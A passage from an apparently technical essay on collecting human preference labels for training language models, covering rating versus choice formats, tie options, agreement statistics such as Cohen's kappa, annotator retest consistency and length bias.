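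Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared two formats for judging answers. In one, annotators scored single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose one of two answers, or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. The researchers took 720 prompts with two answers each from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, half of them about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. The annotators were 33 people on a graduate computer science course. Two annotators judged each item in both formats, at different times and with the items reshuffled. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

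Annotators agreed about as much when they scored answers as when they chose between them. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between annotators more than small ones, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices that included the strength of the preference. When the researchers reduced both formats to a preferred answer or no preference, kappa was 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for choices. They found no evidence that choices give better data than scores.

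The formats produced different disagreements. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two annotators' ratings differed by at least three points on a five-point scale, and the overlap between the items ambiguous in each format was only 0.25. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item.

That conclusion may be too strong. A severe annotator and a lenient one can score the same answer 2 and 5 and still prefer the same answer in the pair, but their choices can differ by three points only if they prefer different answers. The two measures therefore capture partly different things. Annotators also judged each item only once in each format. If they had scored the same items twice, the set of ambiguous items might also have changed, simply because people are inconsistent. The study is good evidence against assuming that choices are more reliable, but weaker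 evidence that the format causes the disagreement. Because it left "quality" undefined, it also can't show how the formats compare when annotators have careful instructions about length.

A form can ask for both scores and a choice, and the order then matters. Annotators scored each answer before choosing in both HelpSteer2-Preference and the evaluation of Cohere's language model in *Command A* (2025). Scoring first makes annotators consider each answer separately, but someone who has just given a 4 and a 3 may feel committed to choosing the answer with the 4. Choices in HelpSteer2-Preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the gaps between helpfulness scores, compared with only 0.55 in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, where annotators gave scores and choices at different times. Commitment may explain part of the difference, but HelpSteer2-Preference also averaged over several annotators, which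 would raise the correlation.

The case for collecting both scores and choices is reasonably strong. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, Wang and colleagues reached 93.0% by training on helpfulness scores and at most 92.7% by training on choices alone. Training the score-based model further on choices raised its result to 93.7%. These differences are small, but scores also help explain choices. If an annotator gives both answers a 4 for truth and still chooses the paragraph, the developer can tell that the facts weren't the issue.

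### Ties and strength of preference

Wang and colleagues offered no tie option for HelpSteer2-Preference because they wanted annotators to look for small differences rather than stay neutral. Annotators could reject both answers only when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

Forcing a choice didn't eliminate close cases. In 22% of pairs, the annotators' choices averaged zero after rounding, as when two slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. Some annotators wrote in their explanations that the answers were equal, although the form had no option for that. A forced choice also makes an arbitrary click look like a sincere preference, which is a serious problem for a developer trying to separate noise from taste.

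Telling annotators to choose the shorter answer when they have no preference reduces disagreement, but it also records indifference as a preference. Suppose five annotators are indifferent between "Canberra." and the paragraph. Without the rule, they might split 3–2. With it, all five choose "Canberra.", and the data show a unanimous preference that nobody has. A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn a bias towards short answers. The developer may want this bias, but it comes from the rule and not from the annotators.

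When people can declare a tie, they do so in a substantial minority of cases. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators had no preference in 20% of cases. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Across pairs of models with at least 200 clear verdicts, the median share of ties was 11.4%, and it rose to 21.1% for closely matched models. One would expect this rise if people use the option honestly, because differences between closely matched models are harder to find.

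Developers used to have a practical reason to avoid ties, since the Bradley-Terry model assigns them no probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces that model within DPO with two older statistical models that allow for ties. In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to the training data then did not cause the loss of performance that it caused in ordinary DPO. A developer who prefers ordinary methods can still collect ties and leave them out of training. On balance, a tie option seems better than a forced choice for pairs of correct answers, where an annotator may reasonably have no preference.

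The form should have separate options for a tie, "both answers are bad" and "I can't judge". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* offered a tie but combined the other two options, so a developer can't tell whether both answers were wrong or the annotator couldn't verify a paragraph. Annotators may pick a winner even with these options. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, reports that human annotators chose one answer in 53% of the comparisons where they had marked both as containing made-up content. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, since one false answer can be worse than another.

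Strength scales let annotators record a preference without overstating it, but the weakest preferences are the least stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 judgements after three days and picked the same answer 68% of the time. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models.

That is a reason to record the strength of each preference rather than drop the weak labels in advance. Wang and colleagues raised their RewardBench result from 91.5% to 92.7% by giving stronger preferences more weight in training. In *Command A*, by contrast, a five-point scale didn't change which models ranked higher, though it helped annotators gain confidence in their answers.

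Annotators need to know what each level of preference means. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one supplier mostly chose "better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the two groups were trained differently or that the second had easier prompts. They had tried to define the levels by linking each to a gap in helpfulness: 0 to 1 point for "slightly better", 1 to 2 for "better", and at least 2 for "much better". These ranges overlap, so a one-point gap fits both "slightly better" and "better".

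Both sets of guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of personal preference. An annotator who strongly dislikes one-word answers, but accepts that "Canberra." is correct, may therefore feel obliged to record only a slight preference. The scale then can't show how much users care about length.

### Confidence and fact-checking

HelpSteer2's annotators could mark themselves as very confident, somewhat confident or unsure about correctness, and had to choose "unsure" if they couldn't verify key information. These ratings help a developer decide which labels to check first, but they won't flag an annotator who firmly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, because she would mark herself as very confident. HelpSteer2-Preference's instruction to search the internet when unsure wouldn't prompt her to check either. An instruction to check every factual claim, even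 familiar ones, would lead her to discover the error.

Developers disagree about which tools annotators may use. Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to use search engines for HelpSteer3-Preference but banned language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* allowed both under strict rules and used language models to check pairs with objective answers in advance, which made the work much faster. Annotators who consult the same model may repeat the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation. For a simple factual prompt, a developer can avoid this risk by supplying the correct answer, as in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. But a reference answer of just "Canberra" might suggest to annotators that one word is the ideal length.

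Checking also takes time. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* paid its crowd annotators one cent per comparison, which gave them little reason to read both answers properly, let alone look anything up.

### Order and layout

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that annotators may have favoured whichever answer they read last. Response 2 also had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs, and Response 1 in 33.9%. This fits the first explanation, but annotators scored the answers one after the other, so reading order could have affected the scores too.

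Dsouza and Kovatchev's design better separates the effect of an answer's position from its quality. Their annotators preferred answer A in 43% of cases and answer B in 37%. When annotators scored each answer on its own, with no first or second position, the A answers still got the top score more often (23% of the time, compared with 16% for the B answers). The researchers conclude that the A answers were better.

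Another test is to show the same pair again with the answers swapped. *PARIKSHA* did this for 10% of comparisons and found that human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. Order effects in careful human judgements therefore seem to be small, though a small effect matters more when annotators have almost no preference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators judged Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of all pairs and Response 1 "slightly better" in 14.8%, a gap that accounts for most of Response 2's overall lead.

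*Command A* and *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) both randomised the order of the answers in each pair, which takes little effort. An annotator may still favour the answer she reads last, but randomising keeps that habit from systematically helping one kind of answer. If the detailed answer always came second, a developer could mistake the habit for a preference for detail.

Lambert points out that researchers know less about the rest of the layout. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested a new form with six trained annotators at Google. With the old form, annotators picked the best of five summaries of a document. The new form let them highlight words to see where else they occurred, and they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked. Three annotators judged each document, with 500 documents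 per form.

The annotators had helped to design the new form, but they agreed less when they used it. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, although it recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The highlighting may not have caused the drop, because the task had become harder at the same time and the annotators had six months' experience with the old form. All six called the highlighting useful, yet one never used it, so a developer shouldn't rely on annotators' opinions of a form. The new form also recorded how often annotators changed their top choice, which Gooding and colleagues found was related to how well they agreed. A form could log such changes for short and detailed answers without asking annotators anything more.

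### An instruction for the Canberra pair

A developer who wants to know which answer serves a typical user, without losing sight of taste, could replace "rate how helpful the answer is" with something like this:

> The user is an adult who wants to know the capital of Australia and has given no other purpose. The two answers appear in random order.
>
> 1. Look up every factual claim in both answers, even those you feel sure about. Mark each answer "all true", "something false" or "could not verify".
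> 2. Does each answer give what the user asked for? Do not mark an answer down for leaving out information the user did not request.
> 3. Which answer would serve this user better? Count extra detail in an answer's favour only if it helps the user understand or use the fact, and against it if it makes the fact harder to find. Choose "much better" or "slightly better" for either answer, "no preference", "both bad" or "cannot judge".
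> 4. Which answer would you rather receive yourself? This may differ from your answer to question 3.

The annotator who thought Sydney was the capital of Australia would discover her mistake at the first question. The one who imagined the user as a pupil learning geography would know that the user is someone else. Annotators who disagreed about whether a one-word answer is complete would have a rule to follow. The annotator who dislikes one-word replies could say so at the fourth question without marking down a correct answer.

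The instruction wouldn't stop annotators from clicking the wrong answer by accident. They could still disagree on the third question, for example over whether it helps the user to add that Sydney is larger but not the capital. They should disagree on the fourth question as much as their tastes differ. And if most people who ask about Australia's capital are pupils, the annotators will agree on an answer that suits the wrong user.

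Four questions also take longer than one, so the developer should test whether they are worth the extra time. She could give half the annotators the old instruction and half the new one, and ask both groups which answer they would rather receive. If the new instruction only clarifies the task, the two groups' personal preferences should be about the same. If the group given the new instruction likes short answers noticeably more, the instruction has probably influenced their reported preferences.

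## Measuring agreement between annotators and within one annotator

A developer testing a new instruction wants to know whether annotators agree more when they follow it. The result depends partly on the statistic, because the same labels can give 75% agreement and a kappa of 0.375. It also depends on which answers the annotators compare and how often each annotator would make the same choice again.

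### Counting agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Suppose Ana and Cleo judge the same 100 preference pairs, each with one short and one detailed answer:

| | Cleo chooses detailed | Cleo chooses short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses detailed | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Ana chooses short | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Ana and Cleo both choose the detailed answer for 60 of 100 pairs and both choose the short one for 15, so their agreement is 75%. This is how often a second annotator would have recorded the same choice. But two annotators can also agree by chance. Ana chooses the detailed answer 70% of the time and Cleo 75%. If they chose at those rates without reading the answers, both would choose the detailed answer for 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of pairs and the short one for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%, so they would agree on 60%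 of pairs.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators get beyond that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

On this scale, 0 means chance agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. Ana and Cleo's agreement exceeded chance by 15 percentage points out of a possible 40. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 pairs, with a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.59.

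"Chance" in this formula includes any preference that the annotators share. If Ana and Cleo both tend to choose detailed answers because they like detail, the formula counts the resulting agreement as chance. Kappa therefore depends on how the developer codes the choices. Many forms record "Response 1" or "Response 2" instead of "short" or "detailed". If the detailed answer comes first in a random half of the pairs, Ana and Cleo each choose Response 1 about half the time. Chance agreement then drops to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.50 for the same choices. The 0.50 measures how reliably they pick the same winner, but the 0.375 is more useful to a developer studying length because it measures how well they agree on which pairs call for a short answer and which for a detailed one.

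Plain kappa counts all mismatches equally, so a 4 beside a 3 is as bad as a 4 beside a 0. Quadratic-weighted kappa squares the gap between the two scores, which makes those mismatches count 1 and 16:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators score 100 answers, each gives 35 fours, 30 threes and 35 twos, and they agree on 80 answers. Plain kappa is 0.70 regardless of how far apart their scores are on the other 20. Kappa with quadratic weights is 0.86 if those 20 pairs of scores all differ by one point, and 0.43 if one annotator gives a 4 and the other a 2 in every pair.

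Weighted kappa suits scores better than choices. On a five-step scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", opposite slight preferences are two steps apart, and so are "A much better" and a tie. Weighted kappa treats these disagreements as equal, though only the first reverses the winner. A developer who will train on chosen and rejected answers should also calculate unweighted kappa for the direction of preference alone.

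Both forms of kappa compare two annotators who judged the same items. In many projects, the number of annotators and the people themselves change from one pair of answers to the next. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from everyone's pooled labels. The developer decides how to measure disagreement: a simple mismatch for choices, a squared gap for scores, or partial credit for overlapping sets. For Ana and Cleo, alpha is 0.376, almost the same as kappa, because they use the two labels in similar proportions.

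The developer should measure agreement on the labels she trains on, whichever statistic she uses. When some annotators score more harshly than others, this lowers agreement on scores without lowering agreement on which answer is better.

### When one label dominates

Kappa becomes unstable when annotators give almost every item the same label. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can identify when a remembered preference should influence an answer, provides an example. Two annotators checked 400 situations written for the benchmark and judged, among other things, whether the user's request was natural and answerable. This isn't a preference judgement, but kappa is calculated the same way for any label.

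One annotator answered yes for 397 of the 400 situations and the other for 394. They never both answered no for the same situation, so they disagreed on nine and agreed on 391, or 97.75%. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, which gives a kappa of −0.010.

The annotators agreed that nearly all the requests were fine, and they never objected to the same request. Their nine objections are too few to show whether they share a standard, so we can't conclude from the kappa that they were guessing, or from the 97.75% agreement that they could reliably spot a bad request. If their totals had stayed the same but one objection had coincided, kappa would have been 0.21. It would have been 0.66 if all three of the first annotator's objections had coincided with the second's.

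In that last case, agreement would have been 99.25%. The same two annotators did reach 99.25% on a second question, whether the remembered preference applied in a situation, with a kappa of 0.985. The preference applied in about half of the situations, so chance agreement was only about 50%. On a third question, both annotators said yes all 400 times, so kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

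The same problem can occur in preference data. Suppose a strong model wrote the detailed answers, a weak one wrote the short answers, and two annotators each choose the detailed answer for 95 of 100 pairs. If their five exceptions don't overlap, they agree on 90% of pairs and kappa is −0.05. A developer would be wrong to conclude from these figures either that the annotators were careless or that they agree about when a short answer is better. Publishing the four counts, as in the table for Ana and Cleo, lets readers judge which claims the data support.

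### When the answers are close

Careful annotators also agree less when two answers are nearly equal in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two annotators each choose the better answer 95% of the time, they make the same choice with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. This falls to 68% if they each choose the better answer 80% of the time, and to 50% if the two answers have equal scores.

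*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among experts. Five people with postgraduate degrees, four of them specialists in computer science, ranked long reports from six systems that search the scientific literature. They saw three reports at a time, spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set, and could declare ties. Two experts judged each set, and they agreed on 55.0% of 600 pairs of reports.

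Agreement rose to 73.1% when the researchers kept only the highest- and lowest-ranked systems, and was 64.1% when they added a middling system. It was 55.3% for the two best systems and 57.0% for the three best.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. If all the systems appeared equally often, each pairing accounts for only about 40 of the 600 comparisons, so chance could explain part of the 18-point difference between the most distinct pairing and the pairing of the best two systems. The researchers also chose the distinct systems from a ranking based on the same experts' judgements, so the experts were bound to agree about a system that most of them put last. And agreement on the best systems alone was no lower than the 55.0% for all six.

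Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that giving half credit for these cases raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Half credit can't explain that increase, because even applying it to every remaining pair would raise agreement only to 77.5%. Full credit would produce 82.9% if 27.9% of all pairs were of this kind. Whatever the exact rule was, the choice of rule affected measured agreement more than the choice of systems did.

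The experts also valued different qualities in a report. When the researchers compared each expert's overall rankings with that expert's ratings of specific qualities, one expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Differences in taste therefore probably explain some of the 45% shortfall in agreement.

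A correct short answer and a correct detailed one are often close in quality. Adding many such pairs to a project will probably lower agreement, even if the annotators are as careful as before. When a developer compares an old instruction with a new one, the annotators using each instruction therefore have to judge the same pairs.

### Published agreement figures

The table below includes figures from datasets described earlier and from two newer ones. *TaP* (2025) presents a method for generating preference data with language models, and people labeled 300 samples as a check. *SocialArena* (2026) tests the social intelligence of language models, and three annotators gave each sample one of four labels.

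| Data | What annotators did | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Ranked several answers | Percentage agreement | about 73% |
| Anthropic's pairs, judged again for Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chose an answer or neither, with strength | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.43 |
| MultiPref, in Zhang and colleagues | Chose an answer or a tie, with strength | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.268 |
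| HelpSteer2, in Zhang and colleagues | Scored each answer | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| *TaP* | Judged pairs | Percentage agreement | close to 80% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Ranked three reports, with ties | Percentage agreement | 55.0% |
| *SocialArena* | Gave one of four labels | All three annotators agree | 39.2% |

These numbers can't be used to rank the datasets by quality. Percentages and kappas are on different scales. An agreement of 73% corresponds to a plain kappa of 0.46 if annotators choose between two equally common options, and to a lower kappa if one option is more common. Even the three weighted kappas describe different tasks. MultiPref combines experts with crowd annotators, while Dsouza and Kovatchev used students. The HelpSteer2 figure includes the contested pairs missing from the public release, so it understates agreement in the released data.

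The 39.2% for *SocialArena* looks worst only because it requires all three annotators to agree. On another 52.5% of samples, exactly two agreed. A randomly chosen pair of annotators always matches in the first group and matches a third of the time in the second, so pairwise agreement is 39.2 + 52.5/3, or about 57%. That is close to the experts' 55.0% in the study by Hwang and colleagues, and *SocialArena*'s annotators had one more option to choose from.

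Agreement in the same data looks much higher when it only requires a majority. At least two of the three annotators agreed on 91.7% of the *SocialArena* samples. But three people guessing at random among four equally likely labels would produce such a majority 62.5% of the time, and more often if they used some labels much more than others.

Measured agreement also depends on the unit counted. Lu and colleagues had annotators mark every acceptable reply among four candidates. The annotators agreed 87.7% of the time when counted reply by reply, but they marked exactly the same set in only 62.0% of situations.

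Hwang and colleagues list agreement rates of 68% to 84% for three other benchmarks of long reports, each of which compared only three or four systems. They partly attribute their own lower rate to ties and to the number and similarity of the systems. But a fourth benchmark compared seven systems and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, so the number of systems can't be the whole explanation.

### Asking the same annotator again

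Test-retest consistency measures how often an annotator agrees with herself, which none of these figures shows. The developer shows her items she has already judged, hides her earlier labels, and counts how often she gives the same label again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a three-day retest in which ten people picked the same answer as before in 51 of 75 pairs (68.0%). The setup should have favoured consistency, because participants judged answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves. They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

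Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but a 15-point difference between groups this small could easily arise by chance. The sample also leaves the overall rate uncertain by about ten points in either direction. The 58.6% is further from chance than it seems, because participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch from a slight preference to a tie counted as a change. Some of the 24 changes may therefore come from people who lost a weak preference but never favoured the other answer.

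Still, if people reconsider about a third of their choices within three days, a single label is weak evidence of what an annotator wants. Cleo might reject "Canberra." once and choose it a few days later.

### Why self-consistency limits agreement

Suppose Ana would choose the short answer in a pair 80% of the time. If she judges the pair twice, the probability that she makes the same choice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If Ben has the same preference, the probability that his choice matches hers is also 68%. He agrees with her only as often as she agrees with herself, even though their preferences are identical.

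The same reasoning covers annotators who differ. Let p be the probability that one annotator chooses the short answer, and q the probability that another does. If their choices are independent, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Their own retest rates are p² + (1 − p)² and q² + (1 − q)². Some algebra gives:

agreement between them = average of their retest rates − (p − q)²

The last term is never negative, so two annotators can't be expected to agree more often than the average of their retest rates. The term also measures how far apart their leanings are. If Ana chooses the short answer 80% of the time and Cleo 20%, each repeats her own choice 68% of the time, but they agree only 68% − 36% = 32% of the time.

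This gives a developer a way to estimate how much disagreement is stable. Suppose her annotators repeat 68% of their choices and agree with each other on 55% of pairs. The difference of 13 points is the average of (p − q)² across the pairs. If annotators either lean the same way or lean in opposite directions like Ana and Cleo, they must lean in opposite directions on 0.13/0.36, or about 36%, of pairs. If agreement had also been 68%, there would be no sign of differing tastes, and inconsistency alone would account for all of the disagreement. (In that case, if the shared leaning is also correct, a developer can use agreement to estimate the flip rate, the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the correct one.)

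Agreement between annotators and agreement within one annotator are comparable only when both are measured on the same kinds of pairs and people. InstructGPT's 73% agreement between annotators is higher than the 68% retest rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but the figures don't contradict each other because the two groups judged different answers.

The calculation also assumes that an annotator's second judgement doesn't depend on her first. If she remembers her choice and repeats it to seem consistent, her retest rate will be too high, and the developer will overestimate how much tastes differ. Consistent disagreement can also come from a factual mistake rather than taste. An annotator who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reject "Canberra." every time, so a retest won't detect her mistake, though it can reveal wrong clicks and passing moods.

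### Four kinds of response

An annotator may also change her label because she had no settled view to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response and recommend a different treatment for each:

| Response | What the annotator does | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no preference but answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
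| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read properly | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real attitude, which may still be weak | Train on it and allow for differences between people |

They propose four checks. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, or see whether an annotator takes a coherent position across different items about the same value. They interpret changes over time as a sign of non-attitudes, and changes with wording as a sign of constructed preferences.

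These categories can be hard to tell apart. An annotator who rates the answer "Canberra" a 2 today and a 4 next week may have no preference, or she may have pictured a different user each time and judged the answer sensibly both times. Repeating the item can't distinguish these cases, but repeating it and specifying the user might.

None of the four checks detects annotators who read a word such as "helpful" differently but consistently, because each annotator will pass a retest. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they judge, or testing statistically whether the same item works differently across groups.

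### Similar prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few datasets show the same item to the same person twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of similar items. They used PRISM, in which people rate language models' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are. Both use scales of about 100 points. To find similar prompts rated by the same annotator, they used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers and compared the lists. They set the similarity threshold at 0.9 out of 1 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

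Both percentages are less reliable because similar items aren't always identical. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. An annotator who gives different scores to two different answers is doing what the task requires. An appendix reports a much higher rate, 54.9%, from a wider pool of 43,933 pairs at the same threshold, but many of those pairs probably contain different answers too.

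After the researchers also required the model to match, 44 true repeats remained, whose scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Eight cases concerned factual questions, and they classified seven of those as non-attitudes.

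These cases show that large reversals happen, even for simple content, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected only repeats that differed by at least 15 points. The classification is also partly circular. To decide whether a response was a non-attitude, the researchers considered whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content, so greetings and facts were always likely to be classified that way. They acknowledge that people might want more or less detail in a factual answer, but expect such preferences to be weak. That expectation is hard to reconcile with how often verbosity appeared in the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined.

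The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered the prompts in three pairs equivalent, but thought that one prompt in each of the other four deserved a higher harm score, so a gap of 15 points there could be correct. In the three equivalent pairs, which give a better test, 29.2% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30.

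The most convincing of the three is a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in a commercial app. The two wordings had almost the same average score, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. Since the annotators as a group saw no difference, most of those gaps probably reflect unstable judgements. A pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems is less clear, because one wording scored 15 points higher on average. Either the wording swayed the annotators or they saw a real difference that the researchers had dismissed.

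### What filtering inconsistent annotators does

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this result, they measured inconsistency within groups of prompts that shared a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than on repeated items or the similar pairs. They divided the variation in an annotator's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's scores, and counted a higher ratio as more inconsistent.

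Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. One annotator might rate a request for safety advice about self-harm at 10 and a request for methods at 95, while another rates both at 90. The first annotator's ratings vary more within the theme, but she may well be the better judge.

Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. Because inconsistency goes along with more permissive judgements, the researchers conclude that it isn't random noise. The scale may explain part of this link. A strict annotator who rates most dangerous prompts near 100 has little room to vary within a dangerous theme, and so will tend to look consistent.

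It is also unclear how the 18.6% was calculated. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority's view on whether it scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority's view on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or 17 and 11 together out of about 150. If the total is about 150, removing the less consistent half changed the result for only about 11% of prompts. Removing any half would change the result for some prompts near the threshold, so a fair comparison would also remove a random half.

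The simulation shows that the choice of annotators can change a label when only five people vote, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Planning a retest

For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. That seems cheap, because developers can't interpret agreement between annotators without knowing how consistently each one labels repeated items. Developers also can't easily avoid the expense by screening annotators in advance, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the researchers' inconsistency ratio.

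One recommendation is to give each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeated comparisons. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random among many options, but not to make finer distinctions between people who choose one of two answers. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true retest rate (how often they give the same answer again) is 70% can easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. A developer who wants to remove or down-weight individuals needs more repeats, while one who wants a single rate for the project can pool the repeats from all annotators.

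Random repeats estimate that overall rate, but few of them will be pairs where annotators disagree about a correct short answer. The developer should repeat a separate sample of those pairs and keep the results separate, since annotators will probably be less consistent on them. For the Canberra pair, the developer would ask all three annotators again, including the two who gave "Canberra." a 4, because a 4 can be as unstable as a 2. If the third annotator gives a 2 again, the developer still has to ask her what the capital of Australia is, to check whether the low rating came from a factual mistake.

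## Separating a preference for length from a judgement of content

An annotator who always chooses the paragraph over "Canberra." has a stable preference, but a retest can't show the reason for it. She may value the extra facts in the paragraph, or she may assume that any longer answer is better. The developer also needs to know how many other annotators share her preference. If annotators on average favour longer answers more than the content justifies, the labels have a length bias. If some strongly prefer detail and others strongly prefer brevity, the average preference may be close to zero even though they keep disagreeing.

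### A length slope for each annotator

A logistic model keeps the average and the spread apart. For a pair with one longer and one shorter answer:

P(annotator i chooses the longer answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ·L + c·C)))

L is the length gap in doublings, so it is 1 when the longer answer has twice as many words and 3 when it has eight times as many. C is the correctness of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one, so it is 0 if both are correct and −1 if only the shorter one is. The weight c is how much correctness counts, and it is the same for all annotators here. The slope bᵢ is annotator i's response to length, and it is negative if she prefers shorter answers. The model is the Bradley-Terry rule with the score gap split into a part for length and a part for correctness. The average slope is the group's overall preference for length, and the standard deviation of the slopes measures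 how much annotators differ in that preference.

Suppose Cleo has a slope of +0.8 and a new annotator, Dan, has a slope of −0.4. They compare two correct answers, one twice as long as the other. Cleo chooses the longer answer 69% of the time and Dan chooses it 40% of the time. On average they choose it 55% of the time, which looks like almost no preference, but they make the same choice only 46% of the time (0.69 × 0.40 + 0.31 × 0.60).

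Much of that disagreement is inconsistency, since Cleo would repeat her own choice only 57% of the time and Dan would repeat his only 52%. Their preferences are clearer when the answers differ greatly in length. If the longer answer has eight times as many words, Cleo chooses it 92% of the time and Dan 23%. Their combined rate of choosing the longer answer barely changes, to 57%, but their agreement drops to 28%.

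A factual error can hide the annotators' different preferences for length. If the longer answer in the first pair contains a mistake and c is 2, Cleo chooses it 23% of the time and Dan 8%, and they agree 72% of the time. Their preferences for length haven't changed, but their choices now depend mostly on the error.

Estimating individual slopes takes a lot of labels. If each annotator judges 100 pairs at L = 1, the slopes have margins of about 0.4 either way, which is small enough to tell Cleo's slope from Dan's. With 20 pairs each, the margins are about 0.9, and the two slopes could easily look alike. Wu and Aji's crowd annotators judged 14 pairs each on average. A developer with similar data can still estimate how widely slopes vary across the group, but the estimate for any one person is not very reliable.

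### What a correlation near zero can hide

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.06 with verbosity and 0.08 with an answer's length in characters. In the original HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per answer, the figures were 0.26 and 0.20. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the newer annotators less. They welcome the change because a reward model trained on these scores is less likely to learn to treat wordiness as helpful. The drop may also have occurred because the newer answers were three times as long on average, and a short answer is more likely to need extra words than a long one.

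Given how widely the scores varied, a correlation of 0.06 means that each extra point of verbosity went with about a tenth of a point more helpfulness. The same average would result if half the annotators added 0.6 points for it and the other half took off 0.4. It could also result if all annotators disliked answers that were too short or too long. Because the correlation is calculated across prompts, it may not reveal a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. If hard prompts tend to get answers that are both long and poor, that would offset the preference.

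Filtering may also have narrowed the spread. When an answer had more than three annotators, Wang and colleagues kept the three who agreed most, and their supplier removed people who consistently disagreed with others. An annotator with an unusual taste for detail might therefore have been removed. The 0.06 is good evidence against a strong shared preference for long or short answers in the released scores, but verbosity could still be the most common cause of disagreement in the pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined.

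### Correlating length with choices

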